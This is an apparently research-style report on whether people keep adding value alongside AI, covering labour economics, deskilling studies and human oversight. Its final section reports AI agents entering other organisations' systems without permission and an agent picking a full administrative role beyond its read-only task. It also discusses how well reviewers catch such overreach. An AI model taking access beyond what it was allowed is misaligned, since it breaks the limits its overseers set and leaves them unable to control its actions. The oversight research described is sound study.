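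On this theory, software should have a long centaur phase, because programmers can read code and test it. But a machine can also practise on and learn from work that people can check easily, so the same property could shorten the phase. Drivers have supervised Tesla's Autopilot since 2015 largely because the car cannot yet drive safely without them. The driving example is therefore evidence of how slowly AI is catching up with people in driving, not of how long people can help an AI that has already passed them.

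How fast the AI improves may explain the differences better. The theory and experiments in earlier sections suggest that teams do best when the person and the AI are close in ability. An AI that improves slowly stays close to human ability for years, while one that improves quickly, as in Go, moves well past people before anyone can build a working partnership. Coding AI has improved quickly, which supports Amodei's forecast for writing and testing code. The support is weaker for deciding what to build, because tests give the AI less to learn from there.

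### Work for people when AI is better at everything

People could keep jobs even if Amodei is right and AI alone does every task better, because of comparative advantage. Economists have used this idea since the early nineteenth century to explain why a country that makes everything more cheaply than its neighbour still gains by trading with it.

Suppose a computer running an AI can write 20 market analyses or answer ten customer letters in an hour, while a person can write one analysis or answer five letters. A company has ten hours of computer time and ten hours of a person's time, and it must answer 50 letters.

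| Who does what | Letters | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| AI does everything, nobody else works | 50 | 100 |
| AI answers letters and writes analyses, people write analyses | 50 | 110 |
| People answer letters, AI writes analyses | 50 | 200 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but the company doubles its output of analyses by giving the letters to people. The AI could write two analyses in the time it takes to write one letter, whereas a person could write only a fifth of an analysis in the time they take to write a letter. People keep work because computer time is scarce and is better used for analyses.

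The example also shows how much the company would pay. Five letters take a person an hour and the AI half an hour, so the company will never pay more for the person's hour than half an hour of computer time costs. In general,

highest wage = price of a computer hour × (person's output per hour / AI's output per computer hour)

If a computer hour costs $60, the highest wage is $30. If companies build so many data centres that the price falls to $4, the highest wage is $2. Better software also lowers the highest wage. If an AI writes 40 letters an hour, the highest wage is $7.50, even if a computer hour still costs $60.

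AI progress can also raise the cap. A computer that writes 20 analyses an hour at $3 each earns $60 an hour. If the AI learns to write 40 an hour and they still sell for $3, the hour is worth $120, and a person who frees half of it is worth $60 instead of $30. This lasts only while computing is scarce. Companies have a reason to add computers as long as an hour of computing sells for more than it costs to provide, and as they add them, the price of an hour falls towards that cost.

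Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people could do something useful, but not that it would pay enough to live on. Where the cap on their pay is below the legal minimum wage, no employer would offer the job. Working with people also takes time, which lowers the cap further. If the AI had to spend more than half an hour briefing the person and checking the letters for every hour they worked, there would be no gain from hiring them.

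### Bottlenecks

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) make a more hopeful argument in *O-Ring Automation*. Their model builds on a 1993 theory by Michael Kremer, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of the whole depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the rest. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others, and doing those better raises the value of all the work.

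Suppose a worker has six hours a day for three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The value of the day's work is the three qualities multiplied together. An AI can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, the same quality the worker achieves by spending two hours on each.

| Tasks the AI does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|
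| None | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| One | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Two | 6 | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 |
| All three | none | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

Automating two tasks triples the value of the worker's day. Leaving pay aside, automating the last task would not make sense until the AI could do it at a quality of 6, three times the worker's initial quality. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes. They also argue that forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do will exaggerate how many people it displaces.

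The worker's pay rises only if few other people can do the remaining task, and AI may leave people the easy parts. In January, Anthropic estimated how many years of education each task in a job requires, then removed the tasks people already do with Claude. In this exercise, technical writers lost the analysis of developments in their field (18.7 years) and kept drawing sketches to illustrate materials (13.6 years). Travel agents lost planning and kept issuing tickets and collecting payments, while property managers lost bookkeeping and kept negotiating. The bottleneck argument supports higher pay for property managers, but a travel agent who only collects payments is easy to replace, however essential that task is.

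Bottlenecks also limit how much AI adds to the economy, and slower gains keep people necessary for longer. Anthropic estimated from Claude's use that AI could raise annual growth in US labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points for a decade, assuming that a gain on one task neither depends on other tasks nor is amplified by them. If workers cannot easily substitute one task for another, the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, because the tasks that AI speeds up least limit the overall gain.

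All this assumes that at least one essential task stays with people. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) what happens if computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which an economy can grow without. In his model, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is the cap in the letter-writing example, and workers' share of national income falls towards zero.

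Workers' share of income can fall without their pay falling. If wages are $60 of every $100 of income, and income grows a hundredfold while wages stay the same, workers' share drops from 60% to 0.6% but they are no poorer. But nearly all the growth goes to people who own computers. The two models agree about how a partly automated economy works. Whether Gans and Goldfarb's workers keep their gains depends on people keeping an essential task that AI cannot do.

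### Customers who want a person

Improvements in AI alone cannot automate work that customers want a person to do. Chess played by humans for an audience is one example, and Wachter's doormen may be another. Demand for such work could grow, since people who spend less on automated goods have more to spend on human company, teaching or performance.

It is hard to say how many people this could employ. Workers who lose other jobs would compete for these, pushing down pay, and customers' tastes may change as they get used to AI. Customers may also want a person for only part of a job.

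In the survey for the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users what AI would never be able to do. Many, especially those with at least 15 years of experience, named building trust and managing people. But these workers were describing their own value, and customers may not be willing to pay extra for it.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson thinks society can partly choose between augmentation and automation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that researchers have concentrated too much on making machines that imitate people, a goal he traces to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Machines that imitate workers can replace them, and replaceable workers lose bargaining power and then political influence. He calls this a trap because those workers can no longer change the course of technology. Machines that help people do new things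 make workers more valuable instead.

In his view, much of the value of technology comes from doing things nobody could do before. If an inventor had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

He argues that three groups have too much reason to prefer automation:

- Researchers see matching human abilities as the great prize.
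- Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process.
- Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. If two companies make the same profit with AI, and one employs a thousand people while the other employs nobody, the first company and its staff pay far more tax between them.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, adds that wages are among the most visible costs in a company's accounts. A hiring freeze improves those accounts immediately, while losing experienced staff does damage later, when something breaks. His essay draws on other people's evidence and does not measure how often this happens.

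Anthropic's interviews with companies support part of Brynjolfsson's account. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that interviewees described most of their gains from AI as higher output, not lower costs. About half of the gains came from doing existing work faster, and the rest from better products or new services, such as an AI agent that answers a dental office's phone at night. Yet of 100 internal tools that interviewees had built with AI and described in detail, 80 automated work that people used to do by hand. A company can therefore augment its staff by automating their tasks one at a time, so its output figures don't show whether augmentation will last or give way to automation.

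Workers also have an incentive to resist automation. Companies need their experts' help to build a good AI system, and Qubit reports that one interviewee compared giving that help to digging one's own grave. Resistance from experts can slow automation even where managers want it.

If an AI alone does a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in the process will lose customers to one that doesn't. Brynjolfsson's remedies, such as taxing work and capital more equally, avoid this problem because they apply to every company. They would have the most effect where keeping people costs about the same as using AI alone. In the letter-writing example, no plausible change in payroll tax would save a job once the wage cap had fallen to $2.

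### How people use Claude

Anthropic has published the longest public record of whether people use AI to augment or automate their work. A Claude model sorts a large sample of anonymised conversations into five kinds of interaction. Two count as automation:

- directive, in which the user hands over a task with little further exchange
- feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and comments on the results as needed

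The other three count as augmentation:

- learning, in which the user asks for information or an explanation
- task iteration, in which the user and Claude work on something together
- validation, in which the user asks for comments on their own work

The record for Claude's own app runs as follows:

| Edition | Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
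| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | ahead | behind |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | slightly higher than in November | no figure in the text |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | no overall figure in the text | no overall figure in the text |

The shares do not add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the five kinds. The June edition was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to Anthropic's page for the index.

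In September 2025, automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the share of directive conversations, in which people hand over a whole task, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. They suggested that models had got better at finishing tasks in one attempt, or that people had learned to trust them. By November the directive share had fallen back to 32%. Anthropic thinks that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over.

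Some of these changes may come from the measurement, because Anthropic used a newer Claude model to sort the conversations in each of these editions. When Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations with the older model, they got 45% automation instead of 49%, a difference as large as the whole fall in automation from August to November. Directive use fell more, by seven points, and it fell across many occupations, so that decline is probably at least partly real.

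The mix of users and tasks also changes. Programmers have been moving from the app to Claude Code, where Claude writes and runs code by itself. If 45 of 100 conversations in the app are automated and ten of those move to Claude Code, 35 of the remaining 90 are automated. The app's automated share falls from 45% to 39% even though nobody has changed how they work.

Businesses whose software sends requests directly to Claude mostly use it for automation. The automated share of their use was 77% in August 2025 and about three-quarters in November, then fell sharply in February (Anthropic 2026, March edition). The fall could be another effect of Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests and now makes up much of this traffic.

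The product seems to affect how much people delegate. Anthropic's June edition compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. In the app and a related tool for office work, the user and Claude typically went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, the user typically gave a single instruction. This supports Brynjolfsson's view that design can encourage augmentation or automation, though people may also choose Claude Code because they already intend to delegate.

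People who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a single instruction, and more likely to work on it in several rounds. Their conversations were about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after controlling for task, model and country. This counts against the idea that people move from augmentation to automation as they gain experience. But early adopters may differ from later ones, and people who got poor results have probably stopped using it.

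Anthropic defines automation and augmentation differently from the rest of this report. A user who corrects Claude's draft three times may count as automating, while one who asks Claude a factual question counts as augmenting. None of the five categories measures whether the person improved the result. A steady rise in augmentation would therefore show that people are still taking part, but not that they are still adding value.

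### Young workers in exposed jobs

If automation were already replacing augmentation, employment would probably fall first among people whose work AI can most easily do. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have tracked this since 2025 in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, with no similar fall among older workers in the same jobs. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

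The 2025 paper used Anthropic's classification and found that the losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate. The classification is rough, so this finding is suggestive at best.

Other events could explain some of the gap. In 2022, interest rates rose steeply and a US tax change made it more expensive to employ software developers. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team compared workers within the same company, which controls for anything that affects all of a company's staff equally, but not for a shock that hits junior programmers harder than junior accountants.

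Some of these alternative explanations now look weaker. The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2024, and Congress largely reversed the tax change in 2025. If high interest rates or the tax change were the main cause, the gap should have begun to close, but it grew between the two versions. Companies may still be slow to resume hiring, and universities may be producing more graduates than these jobs need, so the widening does not prove that AI is responsible.

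Anthropic's economists found weaker evidence of an effect. According to City AM's *Anthropic*, unemployment had not risen significantly in the most exposed occupations. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in them was about 14% lower than in 2022, though this was on the edge of statistical significance. In both studies, any effect comes mainly through hiring. Unemployment figures can miss this because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a shop job or stay at university.

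Anthropic is an extreme case of the same pattern. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the share of junior people among its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, although technical hiring grew overall. About a third of its machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. In its research teams, AI agents worked 19 hours for every hour worked by a person. AI has augmented the company's senior staff, who are more productive than ever, partly by automating work that would once have gone to juniors.

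### What companies report

Two-thirds of the 58 companies in *Working with AI*, all of them Anthropic customers, said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Ten had hired more because of it, mainly to install and support it, and only two had closed a role and laid someone off. Nine had cut contractors, according to Qubit, including one financial company that let go of well over a hundred abroad. Contractors' work was easy to give to an AI because companies had already written precise instructions for it in order to outsource it.

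The interviewers did not choose a representative sample. Customers of an AI company have probably had better results with AI than most firms, and they may not want to discuss layoffs with a supplier that could publish what they say.

In the Census Bureau's survey, 22% of American companies said they use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Such low adoption makes it harder to attribute all of the 19% gap to AI. If the companies that use AI employed half of all young people in exposed jobs, they would have to employ 38% fewer of them than they otherwise would to produce the whole gap. That is possible, because large employers adopt AI more often and the Census question may miss informal use, but it would be a very large effect.

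### What a few years of data can say

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so these records cover four years or less. So far, output has risen, layoffs have been few and hiring of beginners has slowed, which is roughly what both sides expect at this stage. Amodei expects a good period for programmers and then a bad one, while those who expect augmentation to last don't expect the bad period to follow.

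Short-term trends in how people use AI are unreliable. Automation's share of Claude conversations rose by eight points between January and August 2025. Extending that trend would have given about 52% for November, but the actual figure was 45%. The later fall is also unreliable, because it covers only three months and the model changed during that time.

Early success does not show that an arrangement will last. Nobody could have told from the 2005 freestyle chess results that the human-computer teams' advantage was about to shrink. A job's survival can be just as misleading, because the employer may not have tried the AI yet.

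Regular tests comparing AI alone with AI working with a person would be better evidence. Pay would also help to test the bottleneck argument, which predicts that people who keep the hard remaining tasks will earn more. But rising pay would be a poor warning that workers are about to be replaced. In the three-task example, the value of the worker's day rises from 8 to 18 to 24 as the AI takes over more of the work, and it is highest just before the AI can do the last task well enough to replace the worker.

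## How people's own skill changes with AI use

People may learn from an AI, or they may lose skill by leaving the work to it (deskilling). Forecasts of when AI alone will overtake people working with AI usually leave out these changes, as does the theory described earlier.

Even modest changes in skill shift the point at which the AI alone overtakes the pair. In the earlier example of the house valuer, who already has 45% of the AI's cues, that point comes when the AI's precision passes 1.55. If the overlap stayed the same, the point would rise to 1.89 for a valuer who was 20% more precise and fall to 1.21 for one who was 20% less precise. Complementarity should therefore last longer if people learn and end sooner if they lose skill.

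### Colonoscopies after the arrival of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark likely growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

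In the three months before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI was probably part of the cause. His team suspects that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. After only three months, such experienced doctors seem more likely to have lost focus than knowledge.

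The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have been at lower risk, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, stresses that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

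The results with AI add to this doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the tool on, a smaller share than before they had it. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the tool could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Critics also object that the study's other outcomes did not decline significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is a good objection for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which doctors found about as often as before. It is weaker for the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth, the same proportion as the main result. If the doctors did get worse, they probably missed mostly smaller growths.

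### Two studies that found no loss

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such evidence in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

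| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool but kept no clear benefit afterward. The experienced doctors did no better with it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

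Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss could be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against this explanation. Half of the examination rooms at one centre had AI from 2021 to 2023, so use of AI continued throughout. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

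Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven. All three studies followed doctors who still did some colonoscopies without AI or went back to doing so, and this practice may have protected their skill. Doctors who use AI with every patient for years could lose more of it.

### Which skills fade first

Aviation has a longer record of automation. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at tracking the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wander more.

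A person who supervises a machine needs these thinking skills. An endoscopist could still steer the camera well but become less alert to what it shows. A programmer who still writes good code by hand could become worse at working out why an agent's code fails.

Older tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and generative AI can take over that decision too. Margondai and colleagues treat this difference as a hypothesis, because the early evidence for it is weak. In one study of 54 people, 83% of those who wrote an essay with a language model could not accurately quote their essay just afterwards. The study has not been peer reviewed, and critics have published problems with its analysis.

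### Answers and hints

Whether people learn from AI depends partly on how it helps them. Heydari describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, which solves problems on request. These students did better while they had it, but once it was taken away they did worse than students who had never had it. Other students used a tutoring version of the same model, which teachers had helped design to guide students instead of giving them answers. This version largely removed the harm.

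Removing the harm is a modest success, because the students with the tutor did only about as well as those who had no AI. Hints seem to protect learning by leaving the thinking to the student, but this experiment does not show that they teach more than ordinary practice.

Chess players who review their games with an AI get its help only after making their own decisions. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that Lichess players who used AI to analyse their losses to computer opponents later played more accurately, including against people. Analysing more games of any kind had a much smaller estimated effect. But the players chose what to review, and those who study their own defeats might have improved anyway.

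For programmers, Margondai and colleagues cite industry data and programmers' own reports, neither of which can establish what a programmer would have learned without AI. Finding out would take an experiment designed like the one with students. Some programmers would learn a new tool with AI and others without it, and then everyone would work without AI.

### What a study of assisted work misses

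In a study that measured only how well people do with AI, the ordinary chat interface would have looked like a success for the students, because the harm appeared only when they worked alone. Heydari adds that testing people after taking the AI away is not enough either, because it shows what they can do now but not what they could have done if they had never used it. Estimating that requires a comparison group with its own history of practice.

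The Norwegian study had no separate comparison group, so it compared each doctor's results with their own earlier ones. This works fairly well for experienced doctors, whose skill changes little in a few months, but badly for beginners, who improve with practice anyway. The less experienced doctors' colonoscopies after AI came, on average, about 17 months later than those before it. If they would have improved in that time without AI, they may have lost some learning even though their adjusted results stayed flat.

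Deskilling could also make AI look more useful than it is, as in Heydari's example of falling scores. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they didn't. AI appears to add about three points, but the rate with AI was still about three points below the 28.4% doctors had achieved before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may also have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already been using AI.

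### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence that people can learn from a stronger AI comes from Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program that plays better than any person, to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The score for a move was

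100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

with both chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move would have left the player with a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move left 52%, the move scored 97.

The quality of Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose quickly after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. The first move in each game to create a sequence nobody had played before improved by about 1.1 points. These new moves had scored about 0.6 points lower than others before 2016, but only about 0.1 lower afterwards. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

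Shin and colleagues studied the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. Over those 30 moves, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to roughly 18 percentage points of winning chance against an opponent who has not improved.

The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of all moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that no professional in the records had faced before.

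The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so something else that changed around 2016 could explain part of the rise. But a coincidence seems unlikely after 66 nearly flat years. KataGo may also score moves in its own style too highly, but no human judge would be more reliable.

The Go players moved closer to a fixed standard, the single program that Shin and colleagues used to judge every move. The researchers did not measure whether the players got any closer in strength to the best programs, which were also improving.

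### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to people. They searched AlphaZero's internal computations for patterns that lead it to choose a particular plan. They kept a pattern only if another AI could use it to play better and it contained something missing from human games. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each pattern.

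In one of these positions, most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. It calculates that this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve specially chosen chess positions and then studied AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before. Schut and colleagues compared each player only with their own earlier results, so part of the increase may come from learning to expect surprising answers. The test also measured only agreement with AlphaZero on such positions, so it doesn't show how many more games the grandmasters would win. The results still suggest that human experts can learn some of the chess knowledge in a much stronger machine.

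### Whether people can learn fast enough

Chess players have trained with programs stronger than themselves for about 20 years. In that time, the best programs have gone from roughly level with the champions to far stronger.

In other fields, AI has caught up with experts much faster than people become experts. When researchers created GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best models overtook the specialists within about a year, and AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one or two years. People can catch up with an AI that doesn't change, as the fact-checkers in the next section did when they improved until the AI's help added nothing. But they have little chance of keeping up with a system that improves substantially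 within months.

A better AI might also be a better teacher, so people's skill could rise along with it. But what people learn from an AI is something it already knows. If the valuer's whole 20% gain in precision came from learning to use cues that the AI also uses, the overlap at an AI precision of 1.55 would rise from 45% to about 58%. The point at which the AI overtakes the pair would stay almost where it was, at about 1.53, instead of moving to 1.89. The valuer would be better at working alone but would bring nothing new to the pair.

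When people forget things an AI can reliably tell them, they and the AI together still perform almost as well, as long as the AI is available and right. The harm comes when the AI fails, and pilots' experience suggests that by then people may be worse at noticing the failure. Skills can also become rarer even if nobody loses them. If companies hire fewer beginners, as some already do, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experts.

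To keep adding value as an AI improves, people would have to gain knowledge that the AI lacks, including where it tends to be wrong. For example, a property valuer would do better to learn to recognise damp than to study the sales records that the AI has already searched.

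## Human oversight of systems that outperform their overseers

A person who oversees an AI has to correct ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a bug, and stop the system when it exceeds its authority or pursues a goal its users don't share. Trials of doctors and programmers have mostly measured how well people correct ordinary mistakes.

AI systems have already exceeded their authority. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a smaller case inside the company. An agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked it. The role would have provided the billing access, so a test that measured only task completion would have counted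 this as a success.

### When a reviewer who lowers quality is worth having

Suppose an AI agent acts on a company's behalf, and one action in 10,000 would cause $10 million of damage. A reviewer stops half of these disasters but also spoils 1% of the good actions, at a cost of $1,000 each. Over 10,000 actions, the reviewer prevents half a disaster on average and spoils about 100 good actions. The share of actions that go well falls from 99.99% to about 99%, so under the override formula, which counts all errors alike, the company should remove the reviewer. But the reviewer prevents an average of $5 million of damage and causes about $100,000, which works out to $500 prevented and about $10 caused per action.

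The gain depends on the catch rate, the share of disasters that the reviewer stops:

net gain per action = $1,000 × catch rate − $10

| Catch rate for disasters | Net gain per action |
|---|---|
| 50% | $490 |
| 10% | $90 |
| 1% | $0 |
| 0% | −$10 |

The reviewer's accuracy on ordinary actions is weak evidence of how often they catch disasters. If one action in 10,000 is disastrous, someone who checks 100 actions a day sees a disaster about once every 100 working days, so they get little practice and their employer gets almost no data on how often they succeed. The frequency of disasters matters as much and is just as hard to measure. If only one action in a million were disastrous, a reviewer who caught every one would only break even.

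### How often people catch overreach

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, which can ask for permission before each action, would catch a dangerous request. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

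With the costs in the example, even a 5% catch rate would justify the reviewer. But the testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with an automated check. Developers working on their own projects may be more careful, although Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants in the human-in-the-loop group stopped 60% of the overreaching actions they were asked to approve. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and the tasks and participants differed from Anthropic's. Catch rates seem to depend heavily on the conditions of review, so a company cannot safely assume that its own reviewers will match the rate in someone else's experiment.

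Overreach is especially hard to notice when nothing visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the defects that made checks fail but often missed the others while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. In the billing case, too, no failing check would have warned a reviewer.

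Long runs of harmless requests also make people pay less attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model in which reviewers become less careful as requests pile up, so sending them every action lets more dangerous actions through than sending them a selection. That result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that the assumption is reasonable.

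People push back more often on larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual requests. Some may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the rejections show that users are reading the plans.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues tested selective review on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users, and specially trained raters established which were accurate. The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and reached a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and gave its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict.

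The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and people recruited online on 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of several people raised their score to 80.6%. On the 280 sentences (about 15% of the total) where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 89.3%, 1.6 points higher than the AI alone.

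Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of using the same AI to help people with the uncertain sentences, and only one clearly worked. People who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help. They did better than people without help on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no worse where it was wrong.

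People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when it was right, reaching 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. A simple debate, which showed the AI's case for each verdict, made no clear difference. It gave people twice as much text as any other kind of help, and they may have ignored it. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not significantly raise overall accuracy or stop people from following wrong verdicts.

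With more raters per sentence, the majority vote of people who had the quotations was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Using their verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, 3.6 points better than the AI alone. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that people can improve on a stronger AI's accuracy. But the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so it may be smaller on new ones. They also let people from earlier rounds take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

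A later round supports the second suspicion. The same pool of raters, now more practised, scored 82.7% without help on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The accuracy of majority votes improved much less than that of individuals, from 84.7% to 85.8% in the paper's appendix, although its main text gives the earlier figure as 80.6%.

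Dividing the sentences between the AI and unaided people still worked. Together they scored 90.3%, so the benefit came from giving people the right cases. But in this study, people improved while the AI stayed the same. If an AI matched people on the uncertain sentences, the gain would disappear, unless it was still unsure about others that people handled better.

Sending a reviewer only the actions an AI is least confident about works well for ordinary mistakes, because an AI that doesn't know the answer tends to give different ones when it tries again. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would give the same answer every time, so its confidence would be high and the reviewer wouldn't see its actions.

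### How a weaker judge could supervise a stronger system

Scalable oversight is the supervision of systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Most proposals replace the question of whether a whole piece of work is right with one that a weaker judge can answer. For example, an AI assistant may find the evidence, as in the fact-checking study, or point out a possible flaw. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a system that criticises other models' output. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

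In a debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker AI decides between them. A judge who could never find the mistake in a 40-page plan might confirm it once an opponent points to the page. Debate works only if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

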